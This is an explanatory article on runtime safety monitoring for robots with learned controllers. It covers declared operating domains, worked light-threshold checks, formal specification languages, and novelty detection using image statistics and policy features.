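# Condition monitors and novelty detectors for robot operating domains

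## Declared domains, training data and runtime monitors

Many newer robots run on controllers that engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. A learned controller tends to work well in conditions that resemble its training examples and worse, sometimes much worse, in others. A runtime monitor runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when the robot may have left the conditions in which people have reason to trust it. There are three main designs. A condition monitor compares measurements, such as light level, with a written list of limits. A novelty detector scores how much the current input differs from the training data. A failure predictor estimates whether the controller is about to fail, usually from the controller's internal activity.

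### Learned policies and their training data

A *policy* is a learned controller that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. Many policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task repeatedly, and training adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded movements. Much current research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on large pretrained models. A VLA takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements.

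A training set is a sample from a *training distribution*, the statistical pattern behind the data, with its typical rooms, lighting, camera positions and objects. Training pushes the policy to be right on that distribution but does not directly constrain what it does elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes several ways in which the world can drift away from the training data. In a covariate shift, the probability p(x) of meeting input x changes, while the probability p(y|x) that y is the right output for x stays the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime images is deployed at night. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right output changes, so the shift can't be detected by inspecting the inputs alone.

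Most experiments measuring how much performance suffers have so far been simulations. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 simulated tasks, first in ordinary conditions and then with one of 22 disturbances at a time, such as blurred images, a partly blocked view or delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that had tied at 95% in ordinary conditions fell to 57% and 50%, so a good score in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to performance under disturbance. The drops on real hardware in *MambaAct* (2026) were smaller, though the results cover only two tasks. Two policies succeeded in every trial in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar conditions, they succeeded in 87% and 95% of trials at pouring nuts, and 77% and 83% at placing tubes.

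A robot's success rate depends heavily on which condition changes, and it is hard to predict which changes will do the most harm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors for ten models, again in simulation. One of the better models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97% of the time in the original scenes, 92% with new background textures, 86% under changed light, 60% with a moved camera and 37% when the arm started from a different pose. It probably tolerates lighting changes largely because a second camera on the wrist sees the object at close range. With the main camera blacked out and the wrist camera still working, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, whereas three models with no wrist camera lost 50 to 72 percentage points to lighting changes alone. A newer model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)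 shows the same pattern, losing under two points to lighting changes and 79 to a moved camera. For a robot like that, a list of operating conditions that includes lighting but not camera position would omit the much more harmful change.

Some failures occur even when nothing in the scene is unusual. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene, and made similar swaps in other instructions. The success rate dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

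A policy's own errors can also take it outside its training distribution while the room stays the same, and no check on room conditions would detect this. Suppose a slight error leaves the gripper a centimetre from where any demonstrator had it at that point in the task. The policy now receives an input absent from its training data, errs a little more, and moves further off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for simple smooth policies, the execution error can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Richer kinds of policy can reduce the effect.

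More varied training data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), policies trained in 5 simulated kitchens succeeded 30% of the time in kitchens new to them. Success rose to 40% with 25 training kitchens, but only to 45% with 2,500. Tests in familiar settings can overstate how well a policy will perform in new ones. In *X2Real* (2026), all four general-purpose policies scored lower once the simulated conditions departed from the training configurations.

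### The declared domain

A policy works only under some conditions, so its makers need to state which conditions they designed it for. This written set of conditions is the *declared domain*. Its technical name, operational design domain (ODD), comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering society, defines an ODD in its J3016 standard as the operating conditions in which a vehicle or driving feature is meant to function, including limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic.

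*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for makers of automated road vehicles, traces such limits to perception and to the vehicle's own performance. For example, a camera may work poorly when bright sun strikes it at an angle, and water or ice lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance. After declaring the limits, the maker must show that the vehicle operates safely inside them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. The monitor performs the detection. Hawkins also warns that no published catalogue of driving conditions is guaranteed to be complete.

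ISO has since given the declared domain a standard format, ISO 34503. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the format is for vehicles that drive themselves under stated conditions; a vehicle able to drive anywhere would need no declared domain. ISO 34503 uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions in which someone intends to use the vehicle. The two domains can differ, for example when a robot bought for one kind of building is moved to another.

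A list of conditions also needs a rule for those it omits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only the listed conditions in the domain, from permissive ones, which include everything the list doesn't exclude. If the list doesn't mention wet floors, the robot is allowed to drive onto one only under a permissive definition.

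Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the SAE definition from road vehicles to AI systems in general. For a mobile robot, it gives the absence of people from the work area as a possible condition. It also describes a trade-off between a system's freedom to act and the openness of its surroundings. Driverless subway trains and robots in safety cages are highly automated because their surroundings are so restricted, while robots that patrol public spaces move very slowly.

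Machinery safety had its own version of the idea before learned policies arrived. *Essential health and safety requirements*, an annex to the EU's Machinery Directive, obliges a manufacturer to "determine the limits of the machinery", including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. That last phrase goes further than a declared domain usually does, since the manufacturer must also consider what people will predictably do against the instructions. The draft revision of the general machinery standard ISO 12100 that ISO (2025) circulated sorts the limits into four groups:

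- use limits, which cover the people involved, from trained operators to members of the public, children included;
- space limits, such as the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it;
- time limits, such as the lifetime of parts and the service intervals;
- other limits, among them temperature, cleanliness, indoor or outdoor use and direct sunlight.

The draft's use limits also include an item on artificial intelligence, which gives the type of training data as an example. The item therefore combines a stated limit of use with a training distribution, two concepts from different professions. The clause is not yet in force. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the draft failed a vote in October 2025, and a third version went out for public comment in August 2026.

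The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the directive, sets a firmer limit by barring a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself from acting beyond its defined task and movement space. But it excludes most household appliances, so a robot sold for the home may fall under different rules from the same robot sold to an office.

### What a real list looks like

Nexaro publishes what amounts to a declared domain for its NR 1500, a robot vacuum cleaner for commercial buildings, though it does not use the term. It specifies a dry indoor area of up to 1,000 square metres, with hard floors or carpet, that lies entirely within 35 metres of the docking station. Open spaces must measure less than 12 by 12 metres. Stairs, escalators and steps higher than 15 millimetres must not interrupt the cleaning area, and a trained person must be responsible for the machine. The robot's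 sensors can miss glass walls, mirrors and chrome table legs, so Nexaro recommends that staff mark them on the map as areas to avoid.

Staff prepare the building so that many of the conditions on this list hold. The robot itself checks only a few of them, such as whether there is a sudden drop in the floor.

The Autoware Foundation's *ODD Definition*, an unfinished table for low-speed vehicles, is more like a specification. Its indoor column, meant for warehouses, allows a top speed of 10 km/h, temperatures of 10 to 50 °C, pedestrians, and light between 10 and 100 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). The column for outdoor vehicles also has an entry for indoor light, but its range is 400 to 500 lux, which does not overlap with the first. A monitor built from the table would therefore have different light limits depending on which column its programmer used.

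An invented robot helps explain the remaining terms. It has one arm on a wheeled base, runs on a VLA, and picks things up off the floor of a living room or small office and puts them away. Its maker declares it for 100 to 1,000 lux, hard floor or short carpet, and rooms with at most two adults and no children or pets. A cheap sensor can measure the light. Checking who or what is in the room is harder, because the robot has to tell a child from an adult who may be half hidden behind a sofa, which also requires a learned model.

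The bar on children resembles an assumption in real industrial testing. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested three service robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. They observe that the industrial references for testing whether a robot detects people mostly assume healthy working adults whose employers have briefed them on the risks. Children and elderly passers-by may not know about the danger or be able to get out of the way.

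### Regions inside regions

A declared domain differs from a training distribution, and Hodge and colleagues depict the relation between them as nested regions. The outermost region contains every situation the system could meet, and the declared domain lies inside it. Within the declared domain is a smaller region that the model covers because it had adequate data there. This covered region still contains scattered pockets where the model errs because of its structure or the way its developers trained it.

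Their examples concern a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the declared domain. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, is inside the declared domain but outside the part the model covers. A pocket of error arises when the training settings that gave the best overall score left the model unable to recognise one particular sign. To add a case where nothing goes wrong, a common stop sign lies in the covered part and outside the pockets, and the detector reads it correctly.

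The picture also fits indoor robots fairly well. A condition monitor detects when conditions leave the declared domain, a novelty detector detects when inputs fall outside the training data, and a failure predictor looks for pockets where the robot is likely to fail. One monitor can raise an alarm when another does not. For example, at 300 lux, on short carpet, with one adult in the room, the tidying robot is within every declared limit, but it may still encounter a kind of folding chair that does not appear in its training data.

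The drawing simplifies in two ways. It places the covered part wholly inside the declared domain, though a policy may work well at 90 lux when its maker has declared a minimum of 100. It also shows the regions as fixed, though they can move. Hodge and colleagues list some ways this happens: cameras blur, mountings loosen, and a car designed for American roads is imported into Britain. A hospital robot that switches from cleaning to delivering medicines also meets a different distribution of inputs, even though it stays in the same corridors.

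### Misses, false alarms, fallbacks and safety cases

A *miss* is a case that a monitor should have flagged but did not. If a toddler wanders in and the tidying robot keeps swinging its arm, its condition monitor has missed a case. A *false alarm* is a case that a monitor flagged although the robot would have acted acceptably. A condition monitor can therefore raise a false alarm even when it applies its list correctly. For example, it may correctly flag 90 lux as outside the declared limit when the robot would still have put the book away without trouble.

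Both errors add up quickly in a machine that moves all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. Likewise, a monitor that checked every movement and wrongly flagged 1% of them would interrupt the robot about 100 times a day, and the owner would soon want to turn the monitor off.

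The *fallback* is what the robot does after an alarm, such as slowing, stopping, retreating or asking for help. Nexaro's vacuum cleaner has several levels of fallback. At the lowest, the robot itself checks whether the situation is dangerous and resumes if it is not. At the next, used for instance after the robot detects a ledge, a person must press a button to confirm that the danger is gone. At the highest, somebody has to return the robot to its charging station. Stopping works for a vacuum cleaner because it is harmless when still, but an arm holding a full mug over somebody's lap needs a safer fallback.

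A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way of deciding that a system is safe enough. Somebody must approve it before deployment, and its owners must maintain it while the system operates. Its claims apply only within the declared domain. Once the tidying robot is in a room with a child, the argument no longer applies, even if the robot behaves well there. The maker therefore needs evidence that the robot will detect the child and fall back in time.

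## The case for checking declared conditions

Before the tidying robot can check a declared condition, an engineer has to choose a quantity that stands for it, a sensor, a limit with a margin for sensor error, how long a breach must last to count, and a fallback. Light is the easiest condition to measure, so it makes a good first example.

### A light check, step by step

The condition is the lower limit of 100 lux. The monitored quantity could be the light falling on the robot or the average brightness of its camera image. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), written for road vehicles, describes the same choice for weather, where a maker can specify rain by its physical properties, such as droplet size, or by its effect on visibility. The engineer chooses lux, partly because an owner can check it with a cheap meter. Image brightness is closer to what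 the policy receives, but many cameras lengthen the exposure in dim rooms, so an image can keep its average brightness even as it blurs.

The sensor sits on top of the robot and gives ten readings a second. Suppose the readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 lux. The table shows how often a single reading leads to an error at three alarm thresholds, assuming the robot works acceptably at 100 lux and above.

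| Alarm below | Misses at 95 lux | False alarms at 105 lux | False alarms at 115 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 105 lux | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 110 lux | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |

A margin of 10 lux nearly eliminates misses at 95 lux but flags most readings at 105 lux. No threshold avoids both errors, because the readings at 95 and 105 lux overlap. The right margin depends on the home. A wide margin stops the robot only slightly early where daylight fades quickly from 110 to 100 lux, but it stops the robot every evening where a lamp keeps the room at a steady 105 lux.

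Requiring a breach to last for several readings removes many of the remaining false alarms. At a steady 115 lux with the threshold at 110, a monitor that reacted to single readings would raise a false alarm in less than a second on average. If it waited for five low readings in a row, the average time to a false alarm would be about 20 minutes, and with ten in a row it would be more than four months. Waiting for ten readings delays the alarm by one second, in which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre. That delay hardly matters when the light is fading, but it could matter a great deal if the breach is a child entering the arm's workspace.

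These figures assume that each reading's error is independent of the last. A sensor that always reads 20 lux too high gives about 115 lux in a room at 95 lux, and waiting does not correct the error. The margin has to cover such constant errors, or somebody has to recalibrate the sensor.

The last step is the fallback. When the light gets too dim, the robot lowers whatever it is holding to the floor, stops, and asks for a lamp. It might resume only at 120 lux, so that it doesn't stop and start repeatedly around 110.

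### The same steps on a drone

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* how the German Aerospace Center followed much the same steps for a drone standing in for an air taxi. The drone carries a camera and a neural network that looks for people on the landing pad. The team declared the network's operating conditions as heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts within 10 degrees and a mapped area of the airfield. Each limit has a reason. For example, people occupy fewer pixels from higher up, and speed blurs the image.

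The drone as a whole had wider limits, including heights up to 100 metres. At 80 metres it was still allowed to fly, but nobody was supposed to rely on its people detector. The tidying robot could also have two sets of limits, one for driving and one for using its arm.

The monitor has to calculate the drone's height above the ground, because the navigation system gives altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. It does this by subtracting the ground elevation stored in a terrain map. A separate timer detects when the drone takes too long to reach its next waypoint. A software switch treats the network's detections as trustworthy only while the condition monitor and a separate check on the images both pass. Torens and colleagues set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, then tested the system in flight.

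### The declared domain as a set

A list in ordinary language leaves room for disagreement, so some researchers define the declared domain mathematically. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts with attributes A₁ to Aₙ, such as road type or speed, each with a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. A situation assigns one value to every attribute, so all possible situations form the product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. A statement compares one attribute with a value. A specification joins statements with "and", and may negate any of them. For the tidying robot it would read:

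light ≥ 100 AND light ≤ 1,000 AND floor is hard or short carpet AND adults ≤ 2 AND children = 0 AND pets = 0

The declared domain is the set of situations for which the specification is true. This set has infinitely many members, since the light level can take any value in a range, but six statements describe it completely. A monitor can therefore check whether the current situation is in the domain by evaluating the specification on it.

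In practice, c consists of sensor readings. If the room is at 95 lux and the sensor reads 101, the formula is true even though the robot is outside its domain. Shakeri leaves measurement error and time-based statements for later work, so the formula does not yet include the margin or the one-second wait.

### Attributes the list never mentions

A restrictive definition excludes any condition it doesn't list, while a permissive one includes it. Makers write these definitions using a shared vocabulary of attributes, called an ontology. A condition can be missing from a definition because the maker didn't use an available term, such as "wet floor", or because the ontology has no term for it, as might happen with a helium balloon drifting at arm height.

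Under a restrictive definition, the wet floor and the balloon are both outside the domain, so the difference between them doesn't matter. Under a permissive definition, the wet floor is inside, but Connected Places Catapult classes anything like the balloon as undefined. ASAM, a vehicle-testing standards body, instead treats something with no term in the vocabulary as outside a permissive definition until somebody adds the term, and as inside after that. It sets out this rule in its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for declared domains.

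An update to the vocabulary can therefore expand a robot's domain without anyone having tested the robot in the new condition. Under a restrictive definition, by contrast, a newly added condition is automatically outside the domain, so a maker who selects tests from the definition will not test for it, even if the robot will encounter it. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each definition to one version of the vocabulary, and suggests an "other" entry at each level so that a maker can explicitly exclude any condition that has no term.

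Shakeri takes the permissive reading as a basic assumption, so a specification allows every value of an attribute it doesn't mention. ASAM recommends the restrictive reading as the general default, which is safer for a robot in homes. Still, a restrictive definition only settles whether a wet floor is outside the domain, and doesn't help the robot detect one. Without a moisture sensor, the monitor evaluates all six of its statements as true and raises no alarm. Connected Places Catapult accepts that some such risk always remains, since a monitor, too, is designed for certain events, and wants regulators to decide how much of it to accept. Its example is an asteroid landing on a motorway, which is much easier to excuse missing than a wet kitchen floor.

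### From specification to running code

Engineers can write such checks in ordinary code, but specialised languages make them shorter and easier to verify. *Stream-based* languages treat each sensor's output as a sequence of values. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) explains how equations turn these input streams into output streams and flag violations. The equations can refer to earlier values, which allows rules about time. In the notation of RTLola, the stream language that the German Aerospace Center used on its drone, the light check needs about three lines:

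```
input lux: Float
output run := if lux < 110.0 then run.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1 else 0
trigger run >= 10 "Light below 110 lux for one second"
```

The first line declares the readings. The second counts consecutive low readings and resets the count to zero when the light recovers. The third raises the alarm when the count reaches ten.

A monitor that crashes or runs out of memory raises no alarms, so RTLola's tools analyse a specification before it runs. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) describes how they put an upper bound on memory use and rule out runtime errors. The paper extends the language so that a monitor can create new streams while it is running. The tidying robot could then start a separate stream for each person who enters the room.

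*Temporal logic* is another way to write rules about time. A formula might require that at every moment, the light has reached 110 lux at least once in the past second. Basic temporal logics give only true or false, but tools such as *RTAMT* (2025) compute *robustness*, a number that measures how far the system is from breaking a rule. If the light must always be at least 110 lux and the readings so far are 118, 114 and 112, the robustness is 2. A robot could slow down as the number approaches zero.

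*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes predictive monitors, which use a model of the system's future behaviour to detect violations before they happen. According to the survey, runtime monitoring scales well to complex systems but gives weaker guarantees than proving a policy correct in advance.

The specification can also include sensor error. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) describes a factory robot that must stay out of two regions and estimates its position from its own acceleration. The specification adds two error terms to each measurement, one that changes from reading to reading and one that stays constant. The constant error has a coefficient of 0.005. If the unit is metres per second squared, an error of that size would put the estimated position out by a metre after 20 seconds. A monitor that ignored this error would soon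 be checking the wrong position against the limit.

Most robots run several programs that exchange messages, often through the ROS 2 framework. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions, which are longer tasks such as driving to another room.

### From lux to clutter

How well a condition monitor works depends largely on how directly it can measure each condition. The table ranks four conditions for an indoor robot from most to least directly measurable.

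| Condition | How the robot might check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light level | Read a light sensor | The light may differ where the gripper is working |
| Floor type | Infer it from the load on the wheel motors, or look it up on a map | A worn carpet can resemble hard floor, and owners move rugs |
| People present | Run a learned detector on camera images | It can miss people who are partly hidden or in unusual postures |
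| "Cluttered" | Nothing, until somebody defines it | The definition may leave out what makes clutter difficult |

Everyday words need a definition before a monitor can use them. ASAM distinguishes attributes, such as heavy rain, from the parameters that quantify them, such as millimetres per hour. Definitions still vary, even within ASAM's concept paper. One example defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with droplets over 1 millimetre across, while a later list starts heavy rain at 7.6 millimetres an hour and does not mention droplets.

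"Cluttered" is harder to define. The maker could define it as more than 30% of the floor covered, or as more than ten loose objects per square metre. A pile of laundry might meet the first definition but not the second, and scattered toy bricks might do the reverse. It is also unclear whether either threshold would predict when the robot fails.

The "no children" condition is clear but hard to check reliably, because the learned detector it usually requires can fail in unfamiliar conditions, just as the policy can. The condition monitor on the German Aerospace Center's drone protected the people detector, but in the tidying robot the people detector is part of the monitor, so it needs limits and checks of its own. At 40 lux, a result of "no child detected" is very weak evidence that no child is present. The monitor should therefore check the light first and treat the condition as unconfirmed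 whenever the room is too dark for the detector.

Learned detectors also make errors far more often than safety engineers usually tolerate. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) compare typical model accuracies of 80–99% with the safety integrity levels that railways use. The least demanding level allows fewer than one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours. If a child enters the room once a week and the detector misses 1% of these visits, it averages one miss every 16,800 hours, about six times more often than that level allows. The comparison is harsh, because most misses would injure nobody, but it shows that even a detector that catches 99% of visits may not be reliable enough.

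The maker could declare a stricter condition that is easier to check. A simple motion sensor can detect that somebody is moving, but it can't distinguish a child from an adult. If the maker declared the robot for use only in empty rooms, the monitor wouldn't need the learned detector, though the robot would be much less useful and the sensor might still miss somebody asleep on the sofa.

Connected Places Catapult adds that a declared domain is reasonable only if the vehicle can predict the conditions before committing to them. A ban on cyclists may be reasonable on a restricted road, but a ban on being overtaken on a motorway is not, because another driver could overtake at any moment. The ban on children fails this test in most family homes, because a child can walk into the living room at any moment unless somebody controls the door.

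### What supporters see in written limits

A buyer, an inspector and an engineer can all understand a condition such as "at least 100 lux" and object to it before anyone switches the robot on. Connected Places Catapult requires boundaries that a regulator can understand. It also wants a single definition to be used for choosing tests, planning routes and triggering the fallback, so that a maker can connect the tests a vehicle has passed with the conditions in which it will stop.

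The rules are also easy to test. A technician can dim the room from 120 to 80 lux, note when the alarm sounds and repeat the trial a hundred times. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that most condition monitors are rule-based and that engineers can verify and certify them, which matters for a safety case.

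A condition monitor's alarm identifies which condition was violated. If the alarm is "light below 110 lux", the owner knows to switch on a lamp, and the robot can choose a fallback that suits the problem. A novelty detector's score shows only that something about the input is unusual, so the owner has to guess what to change.

Supporters also value a monitor's independence from the policy. Dario and colleagues built a condition monitor for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They assumed the aircraft would get its position from a satellite-type sensor and its angles from an inertial one, so the monitor can reject an image before the network processes it. Similarly, the tidying robot's light sensor works even when the policy misreads the scene. But if the robot's people detector uses the same camera as the policy, a smear on the lens can disable both the detector and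 the policy.

These advantages are greatest for light, speed and position, and smaller for conditions further down the ranking. For example, a rule about clutter is not easy to read or test if a learned model has to count the objects.

### Objections and replies

Critics object first that the list will always be incomplete. ASAM concedes that no vocabulary covers everything in the world, though a definition can be complete relative to a chosen vocabulary. Defenders reply that a maker can restrict the place instead of listing every hazard. If the domain is a particular set of roads that engineers have inspected, any type of junction not found on those roads is automatically outside it. Torens and colleagues used mapped boundaries in this way to reduce the chance that their network would encounter unfamiliar features. The reply is weaker for homes, because a living room changes every day, much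 faster than an airfield. Connected Places Catapult recommends that a definition based on a map also state which changes are acceptable, which for a home would require another list.

Declaring a condition doesn't help if the monitor can't measure it. The runway detector's declared domain included clear daylight and good weather, but Dario and colleagues checked only the aircraft's position and angles, because their images came without records of weather or light. They then added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness to the test images and left the position data alone, so the condition monitor could not detect the changes. They did this to test other kinds of monitor, so the result does not show how often such failures occur in service. A light or visibility sensor on a real aircraft would detect some of these problems, but it would not detect a lens that has slipped out of focus.

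Measurements can also miss the conditions that matter to the task. The tidying robot's sensor may read 300 lux in the middle of the room while the gripper reaches for a sock under the sofa, where the level is 20 lux. One remedy is to set limits on the image as well as the room. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) did this for a camera system that detects intruding drones. They translated conditions such as time of day and type of area into limits on the image, including its average brightness and the size of objects in pixels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe similar limits for a model that inspects welds, covering brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may shift (5 millimetres).

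Image limits are closer to what the model receives, but they make the monitor less independent because it relies on the same camera. Averages also hide detail, since an image that is half glare and half shadow can have the same mean brightness as an evenly lit one. Some image conditions can't be checked on a single image. For example, Belcaid and colleagues specify that objects should appear evenly across the frame, a condition that applies only to a large collection of images.

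The hardest objection is that conditions can interact. At 120 lux the tidying robot may cope well with two adults or with a dark carpet, yet fail to see a black sock on that carpet when someone's shadow falls across it. Every condition is within its limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. Belcaid and colleagues give a similar case, a drone painted green to blend in with grass.

Defenders reply that limits can depend on one another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. In ASAM's example, a vehicle's maximum speed falls from 80 km/h to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The tidying robot's maker might allow a second adult only above 200 lux. Although Shakeri leaves conditional statements for future work, his grammar can already express this one as NOT (light < 200 AND adults > 1).

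This reply works only for interactions that somebody has thought of. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far more than most makers could test properly. More rules are also harder to read, which weakens one of the main arguments for having them. In a plausible example from Connected Places Catapult, a car may not use roads with pedestrians or cyclists at night unless the speed limit is under 30 mph or there is street lighting. Few drivers would remember that, and a home robot might need dozens of such rules. For the sock, the relevant fact is the contrast between two objects, which the robot can judge only through its camera.

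Dependent limits therefore work well for a few strong, well-understood interactions, such as that between light and speed, but poorly for the many small combinations that occur in a home. There, makers may do better to learn the boundary from data.

### Keeping the list up to date

A declared domain needs maintenance, but standards for road vehicles offer limited help with monitoring it. OpenODD 1.0.0, which ASAM released in April 2025, lets makers write a domain and the vehicle's current conditions in formats that software can read (ASAM, 2025). The scope of ISO 34503 excludes requirements for monitoring a domain's attributes (ISO, 2023).

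DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), gives railways a fuller procedure. Its life cycle has phases numbered 0 to 10. Phase 0 is an overall plan, and the next phases cover the operating concept, the system and its context, risk analysis and system requirements. In phase 5 the developers choose the domain's attributes and reduce them. They specify software and hardware in phase 6, and in phase 7 they balance the data and plan testing, operation, monitoring and deployment. The last phases are validation, deployment, and operation with monitoring.

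With this order of work, the tidying robot's maker would have to decide during design how to check for children, while it could still add a sensor or drop the condition. But the maker could borrow only the order of work, because DIN restricts the document to rail and rules out its use for automated systems in general. The document also sets no requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area, which is the check a home robot most needs.

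Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, think other uses of AI should adopt declared domains too. They also warn that when conditions drift away from the training data, engineers may retrain the model and then have to revise the declared domain, which is slow and expensive. A home robot's maker might update the policy every few weeks. If a new version needed 150 lux to work reliably and nobody revised the declared domain, the robot would keep working at 120 lux without an alarm.

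## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector's limits come from the training data, so a maker who retrains the policy can recompute the limits instead of revising a written list. The maker turns each training input into a set of numbers, describes how those numbers usually vary, and chooses a threshold beyond which a new input counts as unfamiliar.

Roboticists were detecting unfamiliar inputs before VLAs existed. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a navigation robot that Richter and Roy presented in 2017. It had an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. When an image looked too unlike the training data, the robot switched to a safe recovery behaviour. It had fewer collisions than the baseline and reached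 its goal faster.

### Scoring an image by its properties

The image check on the German Aerospace Center's drone is simpler and needs no extra network. After interviewing experts on machine perception, Torens and colleagues chose four properties and scaled each from 0 to 1:

- *Brightness* is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
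- *Entropy* measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey values. The formula is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The maximum is 8, so the team divides by 8.
- *Edge density* is the share of pixels that lie on an edge. A Laplace filter gives high values where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and any pixel with a filtered value of 25 or more counts as an edge.

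Entropy serves as an imperfect proxy for contrast, which has no standard measure. For example, an image that is half pure black and half pure white has an entropy of only 1, or 0.125 after scaling, even though its contrast is about as high as possible.

Each training image yields one value per property. The team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to these values. Its density is f(x) = x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where a and b set the shape and B(a, b) makes the total area 1. The team picks a cut-off in the tails, where there are too few training images to justify trusting the network.

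Suppose the brightness of the tidying robot's training images fits a curve with a = b = 3, a symmetrical hump centred on 0.5. One per cent of the curve lies below 0.106 and one per cent above 0.894. If the maker sets the limits at those values, the check flags about 2% of images like those in the training set. If it checks four properties this way and flags an image when any of them is extreme, the share rises to about 8%, assuming the properties vary independently.

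The team tested the method by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Edge density stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape on and at or above 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any cut-off between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. Without edge density, the check would probably have missed the blur.

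### Scoring unusual combinations

Checking properties one at a time misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose that in the tidying robot's training images, brighter scenes usually have more visible edges, because dim light blurs the picture. A fairly bright image with few edges would then be unusual, even if neither value is extreme. A smeared lens could produce such an image.

Torens and colleagues therefore also use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes correlations into account. The maker calculates the mean μ of each property over the training set and a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. The squared distance of a new input x is

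d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two properties, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, this reduces to

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. Take ρ = 0.8 for brightness and edge density. An image two standard deviations above average in both gives d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4. An image two above average in brightness and two below in edges gives (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. The two images are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. If the properties follow a bell-shaped distribution, though, about 11% of training images are at least as unusual as the first and only about two in a billion are as unusual as the second.

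This partly addresses the objection that written conditions can interact in ways nobody has listed, because the covariance matrix automatically includes every pairwise correlation. But it misses patterns that appear only when three properties combine.

### Scoring the policy's internal features

Four properties describe an image only crudely, so two photographs can match in all four even if one shows a sock and the other a hamster. A detector can instead use the policy's *features*, the numbers its network calculates as it turns a camera image into a movement. These depend on what is in the scene, at least to the extent that training has made the policy respond to it.

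The formula stays the same, but x contains many more numbers. In *VLA-FAIL*, a monitor for VLAs, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used 1,024 features from just before the last layer. They had to solve two problems first.

Many VLAs start from random noise and refine it into a movement, so their features vary even when the robot's inputs are identical. The team drew one sample of noise and reused it for every measurement, so that differences in the features come only from the inputs. The accuracy score of a related scoring method fell from 0.73 to 0.49 on one of their two VLAs when they used fresh noise instead.

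A VLA also plans a batch of actions at a time, 20 or 30 in these experiments, and has a separate set of features for each. The features for an action far in the future follow a different pattern from those for the next action. Seligmann and colleagues therefore fit a separate mean and covariance for each position in the batch and use the largest resulting distance as the score. On one kitchen task, this raised the accuracy score from 0.67 to 1.00.

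The maker needs no recordings of failures for this. Extracting the features and fitting the statistics took about 70 minutes on one graphics card. Two alternatives that trained an additional network were about as accurate on average but took more than twice as long to prepare.

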